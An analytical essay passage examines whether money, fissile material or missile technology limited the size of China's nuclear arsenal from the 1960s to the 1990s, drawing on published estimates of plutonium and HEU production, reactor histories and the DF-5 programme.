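The nuclear programme competed directly with hungry people for food. From late spring 1960, the nuclear test areas were severely short of grain, as were Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. According to Teiwes and Sun, Zhou Enlai asked the leader of Anhui to send grain to these places, although the famine had deeply affected Anhui too. The Soviet withdrawal that August made the nuclear work even harder.

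Many government officials opposed continuing the programme because it drew on the resources and industry of the whole country. It is less certain which leaders were on each side. The Nautilus Institute's *Chinese Nuclear Strategic Policies 1958-1972* contrasts Mao, who judged military modernisation by ideological values, with Liu Shaoqi, then head of state, who weighed its costs and benefits. This does not establish that Liu wanted to stop the bomb. Marshal Chen Yi, the foreign minister, openly supported it. Khrushchev had warned that a country without enough resources might lose its trousers trying to build a bomb. In 1963 Chen told Japanese journalists that China would go on even "at the risk of losing our pants", as Time's *Red China* reported.

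The supporters won, but the programme had to narrow its efforts. After the Soviet experts left, the ministry in charge suspended work on the first plutonium reactor, which it had barely begun, and gave priority to the Lanzhou plant, which was much nearer completion. In December 1962 the central government approved a first test for 1964.

This episode is good evidence that China lacked means, since a richer country would not have had to stop building its reactor. It is also evidence that China's leaders would accept appalling sacrifices for a weapon they thought essential. But the dispute was about whether China should have a bomb at all, so it does not show that anyone wanted hundreds and had to settle for fewer.

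### What China spent when it feared war

In April 1964 the General Staff reported that most of China's industry was in fourteen big coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. Mao responded with the Third Front, a secret campaign to build a second industrial base in the mountains of the interior. Meyskens, in *Mao's Third Front*, describes how the Party mobilised about 15 million workers and moved nearly 400 state enterprises inland. The campaign cost more than the First Five-Year Plan and the Great Leap Forward combined. It included new plants to make uranium and plutonium for weapons.

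Historians disagree about how willingly the other leaders supported the campaign. Naughton (1988), in *The Third Front*, says it had their broad support. Meyskens argues that Deng, Liu and the chief planner, Li Fuchun, backed it only in part and kept pressing for consumer goods and coastal industry. In Meyskens's account, they came round in August 1964, when the Gulf of Tonkin incident, a naval clash off Vietnam, made war with the United States seem near.

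The Third Front campaign took nearly 40 per cent of the national capital construction budget between 1964 and 1980, according to *Afterlives of the Third Front* (2024). The provinces it targeted had received 30 per cent or less of national investment before the campaign. Batson (2020), in *China's security fears and the Cold War economy*, puts their share during it at around 50 per cent. Naughton thinks the Third Front did more lasting damage to China's economic development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution. At the peak of military investment, from 1969 to 1971, arms production alone took 11 per cent of all state investment.

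Mao feared a nuclear attack and was ready to spend heavily against it, but he put most of the money into factories that might survive a war. A government that could pay for those factories could surely have paid for a few dozen more missiles. This makes it hard to believe that he badly wanted a larger arsenal and only the budget stopped him.

The Third Front shows that China could mobilise resources on a vast scale, but it is much weaker evidence that China could have turned them into good missiles. It relied largely on things China had in abundance, above all labour. Huge brigades could dig tunnels and lay railways by hand, but making a guidance system required technicians and equipment that were in short supply. The Party told managers not to treat these shortages as an obstacle, an approach that may have worked for building a steelworks but was poorly suited to building an ICBM.

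### The squeeze under Deng

China's military spending fell sharply as a share of the economy in the 1980s. China Services Info's *White paper*, a report on the government's 2019 defence white paper, gives a peak of 5.43 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in 1979. World Bank figures reproduced in HistorySaid's *China Military Spending 1990s* put the share at 2.45 per cent in 1990. The two series may not count exactly the same spending, and China fought a war with Vietnam in 1979, so the comparison probably exaggerates the fall. Most analysts also think China's published budgets left out much of its military spending.

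GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that China's official defence budget rose by 159 per cent between 1986 and 1994, but by only 4 per cent after inflation. The economy more than doubled over the same years.

Deng told the Central Military Commission in June 1985 that China had to carry out its four modernisations, in agriculture, industry, science and defence, in order of priority. The army's equipment could improve only once the economy was strong, he said, so "we must wait patiently for a few years". He thought China could wait because he had concluded that no great war was near. He was talking about all military equipment, of which nuclear weapons were only one part.

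The government also cut investment in the nuclear industry's plants after 1981 and left the industry to find its own way to survive, according to Hui Zhang. In November 1982 the government approved new principles for the industry, under which it was to meet military needs by improving the quality of its products and the performance of the weapons instead of producing more material.

Deng had the money for a larger nuclear force but gave it to the civilian economy. If defence had kept its 1979 share of GDP, it would have received a little over twice as much in 1990 as it did. The military would have wanted much of the extra money for tanks, aircraft and pay, but a small part of it could have bought a noticeably larger nuclear force. Deng had also favoured the civilian economy in 1963 and 1964, when he was drafting a five-year plan built around farming and coastal industry.

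One of Deng's remarks does support the Means explanation. In 1984 he urged the armed forces to help develop the economy, and promised that once China was much stronger it would "not be too difficult" to produce "a few more atomic bombs, missiles" and other modern equipment. He evidently thought that China would want more nuclear weapons some day but should spend the money on the economy first. But he was asking soldiers to wait, and even as an inducement he offered them only a few more. This suggests that Deng put off expanding the arsenal for economic reasons, but that the expansion he had in mind was modest.

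### The price of one more missile

The average cost of a nuclear weapon is the total cost of the program divided by the number of weapons, and the marginal cost is what one more weapon adds to that total. The average can be much higher than the marginal cost, because most of the early money goes on reactors, enrichment plants, design and testing, all of which a country has to pay for before it has a single bomb.

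Barnett's $2.5 billion can serve as an illustration. If F is this initial cost and n is the number of warheads, each warhead's share of it is:

F ÷ n

In October 1964 China had exploded one device, so that device's share of the spending was the full $2.5 billion. Spread over 75 warheads, the lower estimate for 1975, the same sum is about $33 million each, and over 150 it is about $17 million. If the existing plants could supply enough material, China would not have needed another plant like Lanzhou for the second 75 warheads or had to spend any of the $2.5 billion again.

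There is no good public figure for what those extra warheads would have cost. Part of the cost would have been electricity, because China enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which uses a great deal of it. A country that needs more material than its plants can make must also build another plant, which sharply raises the marginal cost. France's enrichment plant at Pierrelatte cost about $1 billion by the official estimate. China did pay for a second set of plants in the interior, but mainly as a backup in case an enemy destroyed the first.

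Missiles are a different matter. Each one needs its own engines, guidance, launcher and crew, and somewhere to hide, and building the fiftieth does not make the fifty-first free. Survivability multiplies the bill. Let w be the cost of an extra warhead, m the cost of the missile and base that go with it, and s, as before, the share of the force that survives an attack. The cost of adding one warhead that China could still use after a first strike is then, on average:

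(w + m) ÷ s

If one missile in five survives, s is 0.2, and China has to buy five missiles and five warheads to add one usable weapon. If better hiding or mobile launchers raise s to 0.4, it has to buy only two and a half of each. But missiles that are easier to hide or move cost more to develop and build, so m rises too. There is no good figure for m in China's case either.

A shortage of money therefore explains the poor quality of China's force better than its small number of warheads. This explanation fits the underfunded DF-5 but is less convincing for the DF-3 and DF-4, which Fravel and Medeiros think China could have mass-produced. Doubling those forces would have been a serious expense for the military, but a small one for a country that was building the Third Front. China could not have matched the superpowers, but it probably could have afforded a force two or three times larger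 than the one it built.

### Richer and poorer nuclear states

Britain and France were far richer than China and also stopped at a few hundred warheads. This supports the Choice explanation, because it shows that a government can afford more nuclear weapons and still decide it has enough.

Comparing China with Britain and France is misleading in two ways. First, Britain and France were allies of the United States, whose arsenal also protected them, and Britain bought its submarine missiles from the Americans. China had no such protection after it fell out with the Soviet Union, and for part of the period both superpowers were its enemies. On security grounds alone, it had reason to build more weapons than Britain or France did. Second, China built fewer weapons than either of them. Even if all three countries were content with a small arsenal, the poorest still ended up with the smallest,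 which is what the Means explanation would predict.

But poverty alone evidently does not prevent a determined government from building a nuclear force like China's, or from expanding it. Pakistan and North Korea both have far smaller economies than the established nuclear powers, yet Pakistan has built an arsenal roughly the size of China's in 1985, and North Korea has built dozens of warheads.

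But Pakistan and North Korea started decades later, when much of the technology was older and easier to obtain. Pakistan used centrifuge designs taken from Europe, which need much less electricity than gaseous diffusion, and China helped it with its weapons. Its main enemy, India, is next door, so it can manage with aircraft and fairly short-range missiles, whereas China had to reach Moscow and Washington. North Korea has tested ICBMs, but it devotes an extraordinary share of a very small economy to its military, a burden that Mao was sometimes willing to impose on China and Deng was not. Neither country has built close to a thousand warheads. Their example makes it more plausible that China could have paid for a few hundred in the 1970s, but it isn't evidence that China could have paid for thousands.

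## How many warheads did China's plutonium and uranium allow?

Extra money would have bought China more warheads only if it had enough plutonium and HEU. China has never said how much of either it made. The most detailed reconstruction is by Hui Zhang, who used an official history of the nuclear industry, engineers' memoirs and blogs by people who had worked at the plants. It suggests that plutonium was scarce enough to limit the arsenal until about the mid-1970s, but that by 1979 China was making enough for 65 to 100 more warheads every year. The government then cut production, which had stopped by about 1987.

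### How China made the material

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which can. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235, to about 90 per cent for weapons. In gaseous diffusion, the method China used, operators turn the uranium into a gas and pump it through porous membranes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly more often, so the gas on the far side contains slightly more of it. The plant has to repeat this step many times, which is why diffusion uses so much electricity.

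Engineers measure this effort in separative work units (SWU). By Zhang's figures, a kilogram of weapon-grade HEU takes about 190 SWU. The number depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in its waste. A plant that leaves 0.4 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent makes about 13 per cent more HEU with the same effort but uses more natural uranium.

Plutonium has to come from a reactor. When uranium-235 atoms split, they release neutrons, and uranium-238 absorbs some of these and turns into plutonium over the next few days. Operators making weapons plutonium remove the fuel early, because the longer it stays in, the more of the plutonium turns into a form that is troublesome in a bomb. A chemical plant then dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium, a step called reprocessing. In the Soviet reactor that Zhang uses as a model, each tonne of used fuel contained about 420 grams of plutonium,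 so a warhead with five kilograms would need about 12 tonnes of fuel.

A modern thermonuclear warhead normally contains both plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU). Its first stage, the primary, is a small fission bomb in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core. Radiation from the primary compresses the secondary, which contains fusion fuel and HEU and releases most of the energy. Designers can also make a primary out of HEU, but this can make the warhead heavier. Kulacki (2018), in *China's Nuclear Force*, thinks this is probably why China chose plutonium for the warheads of its mobile missiles. A country can build warheads that use both materials only until one of them runs out.

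### The uranium plants

China made HEU for weapons at two plants. No Chinese publication gives the early capacity of the first, at Lanzhou, so Zhang estimated it from later figures. A Russian-supplied plant that opened on the same site in 2001 had a capacity of 500,000 SWU a year, reportedly twice that of the old plant, which by then had grown to 2.5 times its original design capacity. These figures imply an original design capacity of about 100,000 SWU a year, which Lanzhou reached only in mid-1975.

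The second plant, at Heping in Sichuan, was part of the Third Front and opened in 1970. It reached its design capacity of about 110,000 SWU a year in 1975, and about 160,000 by 1980. In 1972 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Heping could make between 750 and 2,950 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. By Zhang's figures, even the 1975 capacity was enough for less than 600 kilograms a year.

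Together the two plants did about 3.38 million SWU of work before they stopped making HEU for weapons, Lanzhou in about 1980 and Heping in 1987. Some of this work did not add to the weapons stock. Zhang subtracts:

- 200,000 SWU for the extra effort of enriching uranium recovered from used reactor fuel, which China did because it had little good ore
- 200,000 SWU for submarine fuel
- 100,000 SWU for research reactors
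- 150,000 SWU for the roughly 750 kilograms of HEU that China used up in its 45 nuclear tests
- 20,000 SWU for losses in processing
- 10,000 SWU for 50 kilograms that A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, claimed China gave Pakistan in 1982, a claim that many Chinese experts doubt.

This leaves 2.7 million SWU, enough for about 14 tonnes of HEU. Zhang gives a margin of three tonnes either way, mainly because nobody outside China knows how much uranium-235 the plants left in their waste.

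### The reactors

China's first plutonium reactor was at Jiuquan, in the Gobi Desert. Work on it paused after the Soviet withdrawal and resumed in 1962. In 1965 the government ordered the builders to speed up because the hydrogen bomb programme needed plutonium. The reactor first sustained a chain reaction in October 1966, but it took nearly nine more years to reach its design power.

The operators started the reactor at half a per cent of its design power, and accidents were frequent. In January 1969 a fuel channel overheated and the fuel inside melted. Workers spent more than 20 hours in high radiation dealing with the damage. The reactor ran more steadily after 1970, but in 1972 the staff found a leak in the water tank that supported the core, and at the end of 1973 they shut the reactor for 103 days to repair it. It reached full design power in mid-1975.

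In February 1967 China began building Plant 816, a backup copy of Jiuquan inside a mountain near Chongqing, but the hard rock made digging very slow. As tension with the Soviet Union grew, Beijing decided in 1968 to build another reactor quickly, this time above ground at Guangyuan in Sichuan. Mao reportedly said that the builders should go by donkey if there was no road, and could use his royalties if there was no money.

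Construction at Guangyuan started in October 1969. The next month, Beijing moved the largest part of Jiuquan's workforce there, sent others to Plant 816, and left a small group to keep the old reactor running. The Guangyuan reactor started up in December 1973 and reached design power in only ten months. Its operators had learned from Jiuquan, and it had a simpler cooling system that drew river water.

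A reactor's plutonium output depends on its heat output, the number of days it runs, and the plutonium it makes for each unit of heat:

plutonium per year = power × days of operation × grams per megawatt-day

A megawatt-day is the heat a one-megawatt reactor gives off in a day. Zhang takes a design power of 600 megawatts for each reactor, assumes both normally ran for 80 per cent of the year, or 292 days, and uses the Soviet figure of 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. At full design power, each reactor therefore made 600 × 292 × 0.9 grams, or about 158 kilograms, of plutonium a year.

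Both reactors later produced more than this. In 1976 the ministry in charge of the nuclear industry ordered the two together to match the output of 2.5 reactors of the original design. At Jiuquan the operators raised the power, left the fuel in for longer and ran the reactor for 324 days a year instead of 288. By 1979 Jiuquan was producing about 190 kilograms of plutonium a year, 20 per cent above the design level, and Guangyuan about 205 kilograms, 30 per cent above it.

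Zhang adds up each year's production and gets about 2 tonnes of plutonium from Jiuquan and 1.4 tonnes from Guangyuan. He then subtracts 120 to 240 kilograms because the reactors also made tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the primary's explosion, and neutrons used to make tritium cannot also make plutonium. He also subtracts 160 kilograms for processing losses and 200 kilograms for about 38 tests, at five kilograms each. That leaves about 2.9 tonnes, give or take 0.6.

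### From tonnes to warheads

Dividing 2.9 tonnes by 4 kilograms per warhead gives a ceiling of 725 warheads. With 6 kilograms it is about 480.

The amount of plutonium in each Chinese warhead is uncertain. American warheads contain about 4 kilograms on average, according to Kulacki, but fallout from a Chinese test in 1976 suggested that the DF-5's warhead may have contained 7. At 7 kilograms per warhead, the ceiling would fall to about 410 warheads. China's later designs probably use less, but may still use more than American ones, because extra plutonium lets designers reduce the explosive and make the warhead lighter overall. Using a range of 4 to 6 kilograms and allowing for the uncertainty in Zhang's estimate of the plutonium stock, Kulacki calculated that China had enough for 380 to 880 warheads.

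HEU sets a similar limit. Zhang (2026), in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion*, calculates that 14 tonnes is enough for about 700 modern warheads, or 20 kilograms each. The paper puts the plutonium limit at about 830 warheads, using 3.5 kilograms each. If he is right about both, China would run out of HEU before plutonium.

Other estimates of China's plutonium give quite different ceilings on the number of warheads. Zhang (2011), in *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks*, put the stock at only 1.8 tonnes. Zhang's later model gives 3.45 tonnes of total production before any deductions. Swegle and Yeaw, two American analysts who work with a research institute at the University of Nebraska, raised that total to 5.2 tonnes in *China's Historical Plutonium Production*.

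| Estimate | Plutonium | Warheads at 6 kg | Warheads at 4 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock, Zhang 2011 | 1.8 tonnes | 300 | 450 |
| Stock, Zhang 2017 | 2.9 tonnes | 480 | 725 |
| Total production, Zhang 2017 | 3.45 tonnes | 575 | 860 |
| Total production, Swegle and Yeaw | 5.2 tonnes | 870 | 1,300 |

The last two rows are a little too high to compare with the others because they include plutonium that China lost in processing or used in tests. Deductions like Zhang's would reduce the 5.2 tonnes to about 4.6, enough for 770 to 1,150 warheads.

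### Why the estimates differ

Zhang's estimate rose between 2011 and 2017 mainly because he learned more about the reactors. Analysts had assumed that each had a design power of about 250 megawatts, but a Chinese technical article from 1990 gave 600 megawatts. Guangyuan had always been the harder of the two to judge. Wright (2011) recalled in *New Estimates of Chinese Pu and HEU Production* that he and a colleague had once estimated China's total production at 2 to 5 tonnes, a wide range because they had so little information about that reactor's power.

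Several clues support the higher power. The phrase "2.5 reactors" adds Jiuquan's 1.2 to Guangyuan's 1.3, which makes sense only if the two reactors had the same design power. The core of Plant 816, which was meant to copy Jiuquan, has 2,001 fuel channels, the same number as two large Soviet reactors at Tomsk. Jiuquan's cooling towers were also large enough to allow up to 840 megawatts.

Swegle and Yeaw accept the figure of 600 megawatts. They disagree with Zhang about the 1980s, for which nobody has published production figures. Zhang assumes that both reactors ran at half their 1979 rate from 1980, and that Guangyuan made no plutonium after August 1984. Swegle and Yeaw assume that both ran at the full 1979 rate, Jiuquan until November 1986 and Guangyuan until the end of 1987. This adds about 660 kilograms of plutonium at Jiuquan and almost 1,200 at Guangyuan.

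Swegle and Yeaw are right that Zhang's halving of plutonium output is an assumption. He based it partly on China's HEU output, which fell by about half when Lanzhou switched to civilian fuel. But he also had an account written for the Jiuquan plant's fiftieth anniversary, which reported that plutonium output fell rapidly after 1980. That is hard to reconcile with six more years at the peak rate, and Swegle and Yeaw themselves treat their total as an upper limit. A cut of a quarter or three-quarters instead of a half would raise or lower Zhang's total by about 560 kilograms.

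The Guangyuan reactor's closing date is less certain. According to Zhang's report, plutonium production there ended in 1984 and the reactor probably closed in 1986. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries* page says production continued until perhaps 1989. A few more years at a reduced rate would add several hundred kilograms of plutonium.

Two Russian authors, Viktor Esin and Tatiana Anichkina, suggested in 2013 that the two reactors might have made much more plutonium, between 6.3 and 9.2 tonnes. They relied on unnamed Russian scientists who said they had helped with the Chinese programme. According to Swegle and Yeaw, the estimate included up to 280 kilograms a year from an 850-megawatt reactor at Guangyuan. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, the reactor would have had to run at full power every day of the year, with no time for repairs or new fuel. The estimate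 is therefore not good evidence that China had enough plutonium for thousands of warheads.

The size of the present arsenal provides another rough check on estimates of China's plutonium stock. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China now has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon believes China has made no large quantities of weapons plutonium since the early 1990s. A stock of 1.8 tonnes would allow an average of at most 2.9 kilograms per warhead, well below the American average. Zhang's later estimate of 2.9 tonnes would allow 4.7 kilograms, which fits the present arsenal much better, provided that China has not secretly made more plutonium.

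### When plutonium was scarce

A ceiling based on everything China ever made is a poor guide to what it could have built in 1970, so the next table adds up the output that Zhang's assumptions imply for each year. Zhang cites the arsenal estimates shown for 1970 and 1973. For the other years, the table uses the lower and higher estimates given earlier.

| End of year | Plutonium made so far | Warheads at 6 kg | Warheads at 4 kg | Estimated arsenal |
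|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.11 tonnes | 20 | 30 | 36 |
| 1973 | 0.43 tonnes | 70 | 105 | 116 |
| 1975 | 0.90 tonnes | 150 | 225 | 75–180 |
| 1979 | 2.3 tonnes | 390 | 580 | – |
| 1985 | 3.4 tonnes | 560 | 840 | 151–222 |

The true ceilings were lower than those in the table, which does not account for losses, tests or the delay between making plutonium in a reactor and separating it from the fuel. Guangyuan had no working reprocessing plant until 1976.

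In the early 1970s, China probably had just about enough plutonium for the warheads it built. By the end of 1973 it had made only about 0.4 tonnes, nearly all since 1970, and 75 to 100 plutonium warheads would have needed most or all of that. More money could not have raised output quickly, because the Jiuquan reactor was already running and its operators were struggling with leaks and damaged fuel.

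But China could also make bombs without plutonium. Its first test device used HEU, and it did not test a plutonium weapon until December 1968, so its earliest warheads must have used uranium. On Zhang's assumptions about capacity, Lanzhou had done enough enrichment work by the end of 1973 to make about 2.2 tonnes of HEU. That was enough for around 110 simple uranium bombs at about 20 kilograms each. China could in theory have had nearly 200 warheads if it had used each material in separate bombs, but the total could have been far lower if most of its warheads were thermonuclear and needed both, and some of the enrichment work went into submarine fuel.

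So a shortage of material probably did limit the arsenal until about 1974 or 1975, as the Means explanation predicts. Leaders could still have wanted no more than they had, but the 1976 order for "2.5 reactors" suggests that at least the nuclear ministry wanted much more plutonium. Five years at that rate would have produced about 2 tonnes, enough for 330 to 490 warheads.

It is not clear that anyone planned to build so many warheads. Chinese five-year plans set higher output targets for many industries, and the same plan required the enrichment plants to raise their output too. Nobody has found a document that ties the plutonium target to a number of weapons. Still, the order to produce more plutonium is some evidence against the view that China's leaders had always intended to stop at 150 or 200 warheads, since they would soon have had no use for the extra material.

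By 1979 plutonium was no longer scarce. The two reactors were making about 395 kilograms a year, enough for 65 warheads at 6 kilograms each or almost 100 at 4. They had already made about 2.3 tonnes, two-thirds of all the weapons plutonium in Zhang's reconstruction. Yet the arsenal in 1985 was at most about 220 warheads, well under half the number the plutonium allowed.

### How China stopped

The government started to cut back production almost as soon as it peaked, as part of Deng's turn from defence to the economy. In April 1979 the nuclear ministry proposed that the industry concentrate on converting from military to civilian work. In October it asked permission to export enriched uranium, and Deng approved at once. Lanzhou appears to have stopped making HEU for weapons in 1980, and the next year China began supplying foreign buyers with low-enriched uranium, the kind that power stations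 use.

Lanzhou's switch matters because HEU is now probably the tighter limit on China's arsenal. The plant kept improving, and by 1984 it had twice its original capacity. If it had gone on making HEU for weapons until 1987, as Heping did, Zhang's capacity figures imply that it would have produced about 8 more tonnes, enough for around 400 more warheads at 20 kilograms each.

The government also gave up on plants it had not finished. It suspended Plant 816, which was being built in a cave, in June 1982 and cancelled it two years later. By then the builders had completed about 85 per cent of the civil engineering and installed more than 60 per cent of the equipment, at a cost of around 740 million yuan. More than 60,000 soldiers and scientists had worked on the project, and the designers reportedly meant the cave to survive a one-megaton explosion in the air above it. No one ever loaded fuel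 into the reactor. The site later made fertiliser, and part of it opened to tourists in 2010.

If China had finished Plant 816 and run it at the design power of the other reactors, it would have added about 158 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 26 to 40 warheads. China began the plant as a backup for Jiuquan, so its leaders may never have wanted all that extra plutonium. But a government that was short of plutonium and wanted more would have had good reason to finish a plant on which it had already spent so much.

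Project 827 is weaker evidence. It began in 1970 as a plan for two reactors in caves near Yichang, in Hubei, one for the military and one for electricity. Some accounts describe the military reactor as a plutonium producer, but Zhang argues that its main purpose was to make tritium. In the late 1970s its designers planned to fuel it with HEU, which contains very little of the uranium-238 that turns into plutonium. Both reactors were still at the design stage when the government ended the project in about 1982. By then engineers had found a way to make tritium at Jiuquan, and a new dam would soon supply the area with electricity, so China could drop the project without giving up much.

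The working reactors closed a few years later. Engineers had concluded in 1982 that they could convert plutonium reactors to produce electricity as well, and conversion work began in 1984, probably at Guangyuan. Some accounts say they finished in 1986 but never restarted the reactor, because the Chernobyl disaster that April had involved a broadly similar reactor. The Jiuquan reactor had closed by November 1986. In August 1987 a meeting of the State Council, China's cabinet, ordered the Jiuquan complex to "close the reactor and stop reprocessing", and the government made a similar decision about Guangyuan that month.

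China has never officially announced that it stopped making material for weapons. Wright thought in 2011 that worry about American missile defences had probably led some officials to argue for keeping the option to make more. China now has more ways to make it, since it has built two new fast reactors that could produce plutonium. Zhang (2026), in *China likely started operation of its second CFR-600 breeder reactor*, reports that the second probably began trial operation this autumn.

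### What ten more years would have produced

Suppose the two reactors had kept up their 1979 rate for another ten years, from 1980 to 1989:

10 × (190 + 205) = 3,950 kilograms

That is nearly 4 tonnes, compared with the about 1.1 tonnes that Zhang thinks they made after 1979. It would have brought total production to about 6.3 tonnes. After deductions for losses, tritium production and tests, China would have had roughly 5.6 tonnes, about twice its present stock and enough for 930 warheads at 6 kilograms each or 1,400 at 4 kilograms each.

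Highly enriched uranium (HEU) production could nearly have kept pace. In 1980 the Lanzhou and Heping enrichment plants had a combined capacity of about 330,000 separative work units a year, enough to produce about 1.7 tonnes of HEU, or about 85 warheads' worth. Ten years at that rate would have supplied around 850 more warheads, although submarine and research reactors would have needed some of this enrichment capacity.

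Jiuquan could probably have lasted that long. According to Swegle and Yeaw, the official Chinese history reports that tests and research in the early 1980s showed the reactor could run for 30 years instead of 15, which would have taken it to about 1996. The government closed it after 20. Both reactors had also become more reliable and productive shortly before the cuts. After about 1980, then, China's own policy limited its plutonium, and a limit of 480 or 725 warheads cannot explain why the arsenal stayed near 230.

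### Did the economy force the decision?

A defender of the Means explanation could reply that China stopped production because it could no longer afford it. Production was expensive. Making 395 kilograms of plutonium a year, at 420 grams per tonne of fuel, would have used more than 900 tonnes of uranium annually in a country short of good ore, and the diffusion plants needed huge amounts of electricity. Once the industry had to support itself, a plant could earn money by enriching uranium for export but not by enriching it for warheads.

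These pressures explain why the government wanted to save money on nuclear material, but not why it thought this was safe. China had already paid for the reactors, the enrichment plants and most of Plant 816. It had kept its nuclear programme going through the famine, when it was far poorer. While it was closing military plants, it increased investment in civilian nuclear power and in 1984 began building a power station at Qinshan, near Shanghai. If the leaders had thought the arsenal dangerously small, they could have kept the two working reactors running for much less than it had cost to build them.

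Another objection is that China's large stock of unused plutonium may have been an ordinary reserve. In his 2026 paper on enrichment, Zhang calculates that the other nuclear powers hold enough fissile material for 3.5 to 4.6 times their current arsenals. Before 2016, China had enough plutonium for about 3.5 to 4 times its arsenal.

But the United States and Russia have such large reserves partly because they dismantled most of the warheads they once had, and China never had a larger arsenal to dismantle. Its 235 warheads in 2005 used 0.9 to 1.4 tonnes of its plutonium, so between half and two-thirds of the stock was not in weapons nearly twenty years after production ended. Whether or not China thought of the rest as a reserve, it could have at least doubled its arsenal without producing more plutonium.

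That stock also made it easier for China to stop producing plutonium. When Deng promised the armed forces in 1984 that they could have more bombs later, the plutonium for them was already in store. Closing the reactors is therefore good evidence that China's leaders did not want more warheads in the 1980s, but much weaker evidence that they had permanently given up on building more.

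## Did missile and warhead technology hold the arsenal back?

By the end of the 1970s China had plenty of plutonium, but it also needed missiles to deliver its warheads. Its missiles arrived late, took a long time to prepare and were easy for an enemy to find. Its early warheads were so heavy that each missile could carry only one. Poor technology explains much about the quality of the force but less about its size, because China built few even of the missiles it had already mastered.

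### Sixteen years to field the DF-5

In 1965 the Central Special Committee, the Party body in charge of strategic weapons, approved a plan for "four types of missiles in eight years". Hui Zhang reports that planners intended the most ambitious of the four, the DF-5, for targets in the continental United States. On that schedule it should have been ready by 1973.

China first flew the DF-5 in September 1971, over a shortened range. The next year American intelligence thought it might enter service in late 1974 at the earliest, but according to FAS's *DF-5*, development problems ruled that out. In January 1974 the defence science commission called for a "trial operational deployment" of the DF-4 and DF-5 to meet an "urgent demand for war-fighting readiness", according to Ray's history of the Chinese neutron bomb, *Red China's "Capitalist Bomb"* (2015). The DF-5 did not enter service for another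 seven years. This is strong evidence that technology delayed the ICBM, because China's leaders wanted it before engineers could supply it.

The missile programme also had to compete with satellite launches for rockets. b14643.eu's *The Chinese DF-5 missile*, an enthusiast's history, says that engineers converted all four remaining missiles of the first design into satellite launchers. The first lost control shortly after take-off in November 1974. Work on the missile resumed in May 1975, with changes to make the first stage more reliable. The satellite launches helped to prove the rocket, but they suggest that the ICBM was not always the priority.

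In September 1977 the Central Military Commission ordered the engineers to finish the DF-5 before 1980, and they nearly met the deadline. A reduced-range test succeeded in October 1978, and several more followed in 1979. In May 1980 China fired two missiles into the Pacific. The first flew about 6,000 miles as planned, but the second may have come down some 800 miles off course. China put its first two DF-5s into silos in 1981, sixteen years after approving the programme.

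Sources disagree about how much of the United States these missiles could reach. FAS gives the original version a range of 10,000 to 12,000 kilometres, enough only for the western states, while other accounts say it could reach the whole country. In 1983 China introduced the DF-5A, which had a range of more than 13,000 kilometres and better guidance. This upgrade seems to conflict with Zhao's report that Deng's government did not fund the DF-5 well enough for it to reach the United States reliably. Both could be right if the money paid for a better design but not for enough test flights to make it dependable.

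China deployed the DF-5 very slowly. Most sources counted only four deployed DF-5s as late as 1992. Later estimates collected by FAS give 8 to 11 in 1995 and at least 13 at the end of 1997. In September 1998 a CIA official put the force at about twenty and said most of the missiles were aimed at the United States, according to the Wisconsin Project's *China's Ballistic Missiles Update* (1999). Early estimates may have missed some missiles, but China still took about seventeen years to field about twenty missiles of a type that already worked, little more than one a year.

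### Why the missiles were exposed

The DF-5 burned two liquids that ignite on contact. Both are poisonous and corrosive, so handling them was slow and dangerous. At first China kept the missiles lying flat in tunnels under mountains. As with the older missiles, crews had to bring each one outside before firing, a method whose Chinese name meant "shooting a firecracker outside the front door". Filling the missile's tanks apparently took about two hours.

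An ICBM takes about half an hour to fly between continents, and China had no early warning of an attack, so the crews could not have launched before the enemy's missiles landed. They would have had to wait in the tunnels, hope the entrances survived, and then spend two hours in the open before launching.

Crews could keep a missile in a silo ready to fire, but a silo cannot move. Once a satellite had photographed it, an enemy could aim at it for years. China dug shallow holes with imitation covers as decoys, which would have forced an attacker to use more warheads. The decoys were cheap, but they offered limited protection against the Soviet Union, which had tens of thousands of warheads.

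The missile force also needed many people. The Chinese state television programme *亮剑、突破！东风-5洲际导弹首射历史影像公开* (CCTV News, 2026) described the force of 1980 as technically backward, with complicated procedures. A soldier interviewed in it recalled the saying "a thousand people to one gun" from his early service, when years could pass between launches. A small unit can now fire a missile by itself. The programme celebrates modern progress, so state television had some reason to make the old days sound bad, but the account matches what foreign analysts wrote at the time.

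Solid fuel removes most of these problems. The manufacturer casts it inside the missile, where it can stay for years, so the crew has no tanks to fill. China designed its first solid-fuel ballistic missile, the JL-1, for the Xia submarine. It had a range of about 1,700 kilometres, so from the Pacific it could have reached cities in the Soviet Far East but not Moscow.

A missile submarine should be the safest place for a small arsenal because it is hard to find. According to Fravel and Medeiros, China launched the Xia in 1985, but the submarine went in for a refit in the mid-1990s without having made a deterrent patrol. One submarine would not have been able to patrol continuously, since it would have spent much of its time in port.

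Engineers had more success with a land-based version of the JL-1, the DF-21, which used a mobile launcher and began to enter service around the start of the 1990s. This gave China a nuclear missile that could move and fire fairly quickly, but only at targets in the region. A solid-fuel missile with intercontinental range had to be much larger, and China did not field one until 2006.

### Why weight matters

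A lighter warhead lets the same rocket fly further. The speed that a rocket stage gains is:

v = u × ln(m₀ ÷ m₁)

Here u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass when the engine starts and m₁ is the mass when the fuel is used up. Suppose the last stage of a missile weighs 2 tonnes empty and holds 20 tonnes of fuel, with an exhaust speed of 2.8 kilometres a second. With a payload of 3 tonnes, it gains 2.8 × ln(25 ÷ 5), or 4.5 kilometres a second. With half that payload, it gains 5.3. At the speed of an ICBM, even a tenth of this extra speed adds hundreds of kilometres to the range.

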